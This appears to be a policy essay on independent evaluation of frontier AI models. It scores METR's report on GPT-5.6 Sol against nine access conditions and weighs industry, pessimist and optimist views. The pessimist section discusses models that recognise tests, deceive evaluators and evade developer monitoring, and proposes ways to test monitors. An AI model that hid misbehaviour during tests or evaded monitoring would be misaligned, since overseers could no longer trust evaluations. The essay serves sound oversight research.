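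Inspections are useful partly because a company has many models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may correctly find that the best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal version. Records of computing use can reveal models that the company didn't mention. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests security measures for evaluators working inside a company, such as company-managed devices and activity logs. A company that manages the devices may be able to read draft reports, and the paper cautions that too much control over evaluators' notes or records could make their work less credible.

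Evaluators who are free to publish must still decide what they should publish. UK AISI lists this among the questions that members of the international network had not settled, because openness about methods can help others reproduce a dangerous ability. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators at least explain why they developed a test, which risks it addresses and which situations the results apply to, all of which they can do without revealing how to reproduce a dangerous ability.

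Access also doesn't make up for a financial conflict of interest. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of its work, but it discloses this and refuses payment that depends on the result. Readers need every evaluator to disclose whether companies covered its costs.

### Routine tests and high-risk models

Every evaluation that a developer cites as evidence of safety should meet the conditions that take less work: the run log, a random sample of transcripts, the release checkpoint, control over elicitation, a matching check and freedom to publish. Brundage and colleagues include samples of test logs and a matching check only from level 2. Both belong in the basic set because they take little work compared with months of interviews, and without them even a careful evaluator may test the wrong model or confirm a selected result.

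For a minor update, it is harder to justify giving evaluators a version of the model without refusals, its raw chain of thought, a month to work and an inspection of original records. Each is expensive or creates a substantial security risk. They are justified when a test that misses a dangerous capability could help someone carry out a serious attack, or when the model could do serious damage inside the company.

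Brundage and colleagues offer a possible definition of the most advanced developers, which covers any company that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. Officials could apply this definition before any safety test begins because it does not depend on the results. They would still have to exempt these companies' minor updates, or evaluators would spend a month on each.

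### How the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation scores

Readers can compare any published evaluation with these conditions. The table does this for METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). "Not reported" means the report does not mention the item, so OpenAI may still have provided it.

| Condition | What METR reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Log of all relevant runs | OpenAI shared other test scores; no mention of a log | Not reported |
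| Transcripts of the developer's tests | Scores and incidents; no mention of transcripts | Not reported |
| Release checkpoint and version without refusals | Access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Met |
| Raw chain of thought | Access through the interface | Met |
| Control over elicitation | METR used its own tasks and software; no mention of further training | Partly met |
| About a month | No dates for the period of access | Not reported |
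| Proof that the models match | METR named the final checkpoint but described no check | Not reported |
| Inspection of original records | Questionnaire answers and incidents that OpenAI chose to share | Not met |
| Freedom to publish | OpenAI had to approve the post, and could legally block conclusions based on non-public information | Partly met |

METR had good access to the model but much less access to OpenAI's evidence about it. Its evaluation is therefore more useful for learning what the model did in METR's tests than for checking whether OpenAI fully reported its own tests. Readers can score the row on publication limits only because METR described those limits openly. METR is also a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, which shows that an evaluator can help write minimum conditions and still need a developer to approve its text.

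Other evaluators filled some of the gaps. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers biological risks. SecureBio chose the methods and tested with OpenAI's filters off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also lists tests by the UK institute and Apollo Research. Several reports show more of a model's abilities than one does, but they can all miss the same problem. SecureBio wrote that its main results came from a checkpoint that "was stated to be" the representative launch candidate. If OpenAI had been wrong about the version, every evaluator that relied on its word could have repeated the mistake.

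### Industry's case for fitting access to the claim

The Frontier Model Forum reasonably objects to any fixed list of required access, because the access an evaluator needs depends on the question. An evaluator checking whether a company followed its release procedure needs decision records and interviews, and may not need the model. Giving that evaluator a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests would create a security risk for no benefit.

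The evidence an evaluator needs also depends on whether the developer claims that a model can do something or that it cannot. If a developer announces that a model broke into a network unaided, one genuine success proves that it can happen, so the evaluator mainly needs the full records of that attempt and the number of other attempts. If the developer claims that the model cannot do it, the evaluator has to check that the failures weren't caused by poor elicitation, refusals or broken tools, and that no other runs succeeded. A company that makes only the positive claim can fairly ask for a shorter list of requirements.

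This supports matching access to the claim, but not letting the developer decide what access each claim needs. The forum suggests repeating a test when a model falls just short of a danger threshold, but an evaluator cannot identify such cases if the developer shows only one of 20 results. The forum also expects reviewers of a company's safety argument to notice when it uses only the favourable data, which they cannot do if that is all they receive.

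The forum's report itself acknowledges that documents describe how a company intended a system to work and may not show how it behaves in practice. This is a good argument for inspections, because a right to see the original records would let evaluators check whether the two differ.

The forum also wants to protect intellectual property such as training data and weights, but none of the nine conditions requires the developer to give an evaluator a copy of either.

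### The pessimist's reply

Some people who worry about advanced AI would reject the whole exercise, because if a model can recognise a test and deceive the people running it, even a complete set of transcripts may show only good behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) makes a version of this argument and concludes that outside evaluators will need white-box access to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol partly supports this view, since METR conceded that an ordinary test before release could not rule out that models were learning to evade a developer's monitoring.

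The nine conditions can show which tests a company ran, on which model and with what results, but they can't prove that a capable model is safe. This information is useful even to someone who thinks reassuring results prove little, because dangerous results are still evidence of danger. For example, an evaluator who finds a successful break-in among the unpublished runs can tell that the published claim was wrong without a theory of machine deception.

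Deeper access could also narrow the dispute over monitoring. Evaluators could plant 50 harmless imitations of misbehaviour in a company's logs and count how many its monitoring system flags. If the system flagged all 50, it would probably miss less than 6% of real misbehaviour of that kind. The test would reveal little about tricks that nobody had thought to imitate, so someone who expects a model to invent such tricks could accept the results and still oppose its release.

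### The optimist's reply

Others think that laboratory tests exaggerate the danger. A practice network has no staff to notice an intruder, and answering a virology question correctly is much easier than causing an epidemic. SecureBio's report partly supports this view. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals found a known way to get DNA designs past one commercial screening system on the large majority of attempts. SecureBio added that the method would be inconvenient for a real attacker, which the success rate alone does not show.

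The version with safeguards refused that task outright. But after the model's limited release, SecureBio found that it refused only 66% of a set of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

Better access can bring tests closer to ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and had the new model write a new last reply to each. Automated graders then checked these replies for violations of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy.

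OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5 by comparing a simulation with the model's actual record. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, which is encouraging for common problems, but the errors were larger for rarer kinds of answers. Catastrophic misuse is extremely rare, so the method would be least reliable where an error would do the most harm. It also counts forbidden answers without measuring how many people they harm. An outside evaluator would need OpenAI's conversation data to repeat the exercise, which raises privacy problems that a test on an invented network does not.

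Studies of human uplift address the optimist's doubt more directly. Researchers compare people who use the model with people who have only, say, internet search. If both groups do equally well, the model's high score on a biology test is less alarming. Evaluators could run these studies with ordinary model access, but they need participants and enough time, which is another reason to allow a month.

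With the log, the transcripts and a proper test of elicitation, the concealment skeptic and the hype skeptic could settle whether the fifty failed break-ins were real failures. They might agree, for example, that the model succeeds in 2% of attempts with good tools, but still disagree about how many criminals would try, how well real companies would defend themselves and how much risk is worth taking for a useful product. More access to the developer would help a little with the first two questions, by providing records of misuse, but it wouldn't help with the third.

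### Would independent tests change anyone's mind?

Brundage and colleagues want audits to give justified confidence even to people who strongly distrust AI companies. But they think a very skeptical reader would not rely on even a level 3 audit when the stakes are very high, because it could still miss sophisticated deception. They base this on reasoning about how audits work and do not measure how readers respond.

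Duke's re-examination of the heart attacks in the RECORD drug trial reassured members of the FDA's panel about the trial but not about the drug. The critic Steven Nissen objected that GSK had supplied the files. One dispute among experts can't show how politicians or the public would react to an AI audit, but it suggests that a skeptic may care as much about where the evidence came from as about the evaluator's skill.

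An experiment could test this. Researchers could tell half the participants that the model succeeded at the practice break-in and the other half that it failed. Within each half, only the source of the result would vary: the developer's own statement, a report the developer had approved, or a report by an evaluator who had the full log and could publish freely. The informative responses would come from people who did not want to believe the result they read, such as a hype skeptic who reads that the break-in was real. If the evaluator's access made no difference to them, the nine conditions might still make test results more accurate, but not more persuasive.
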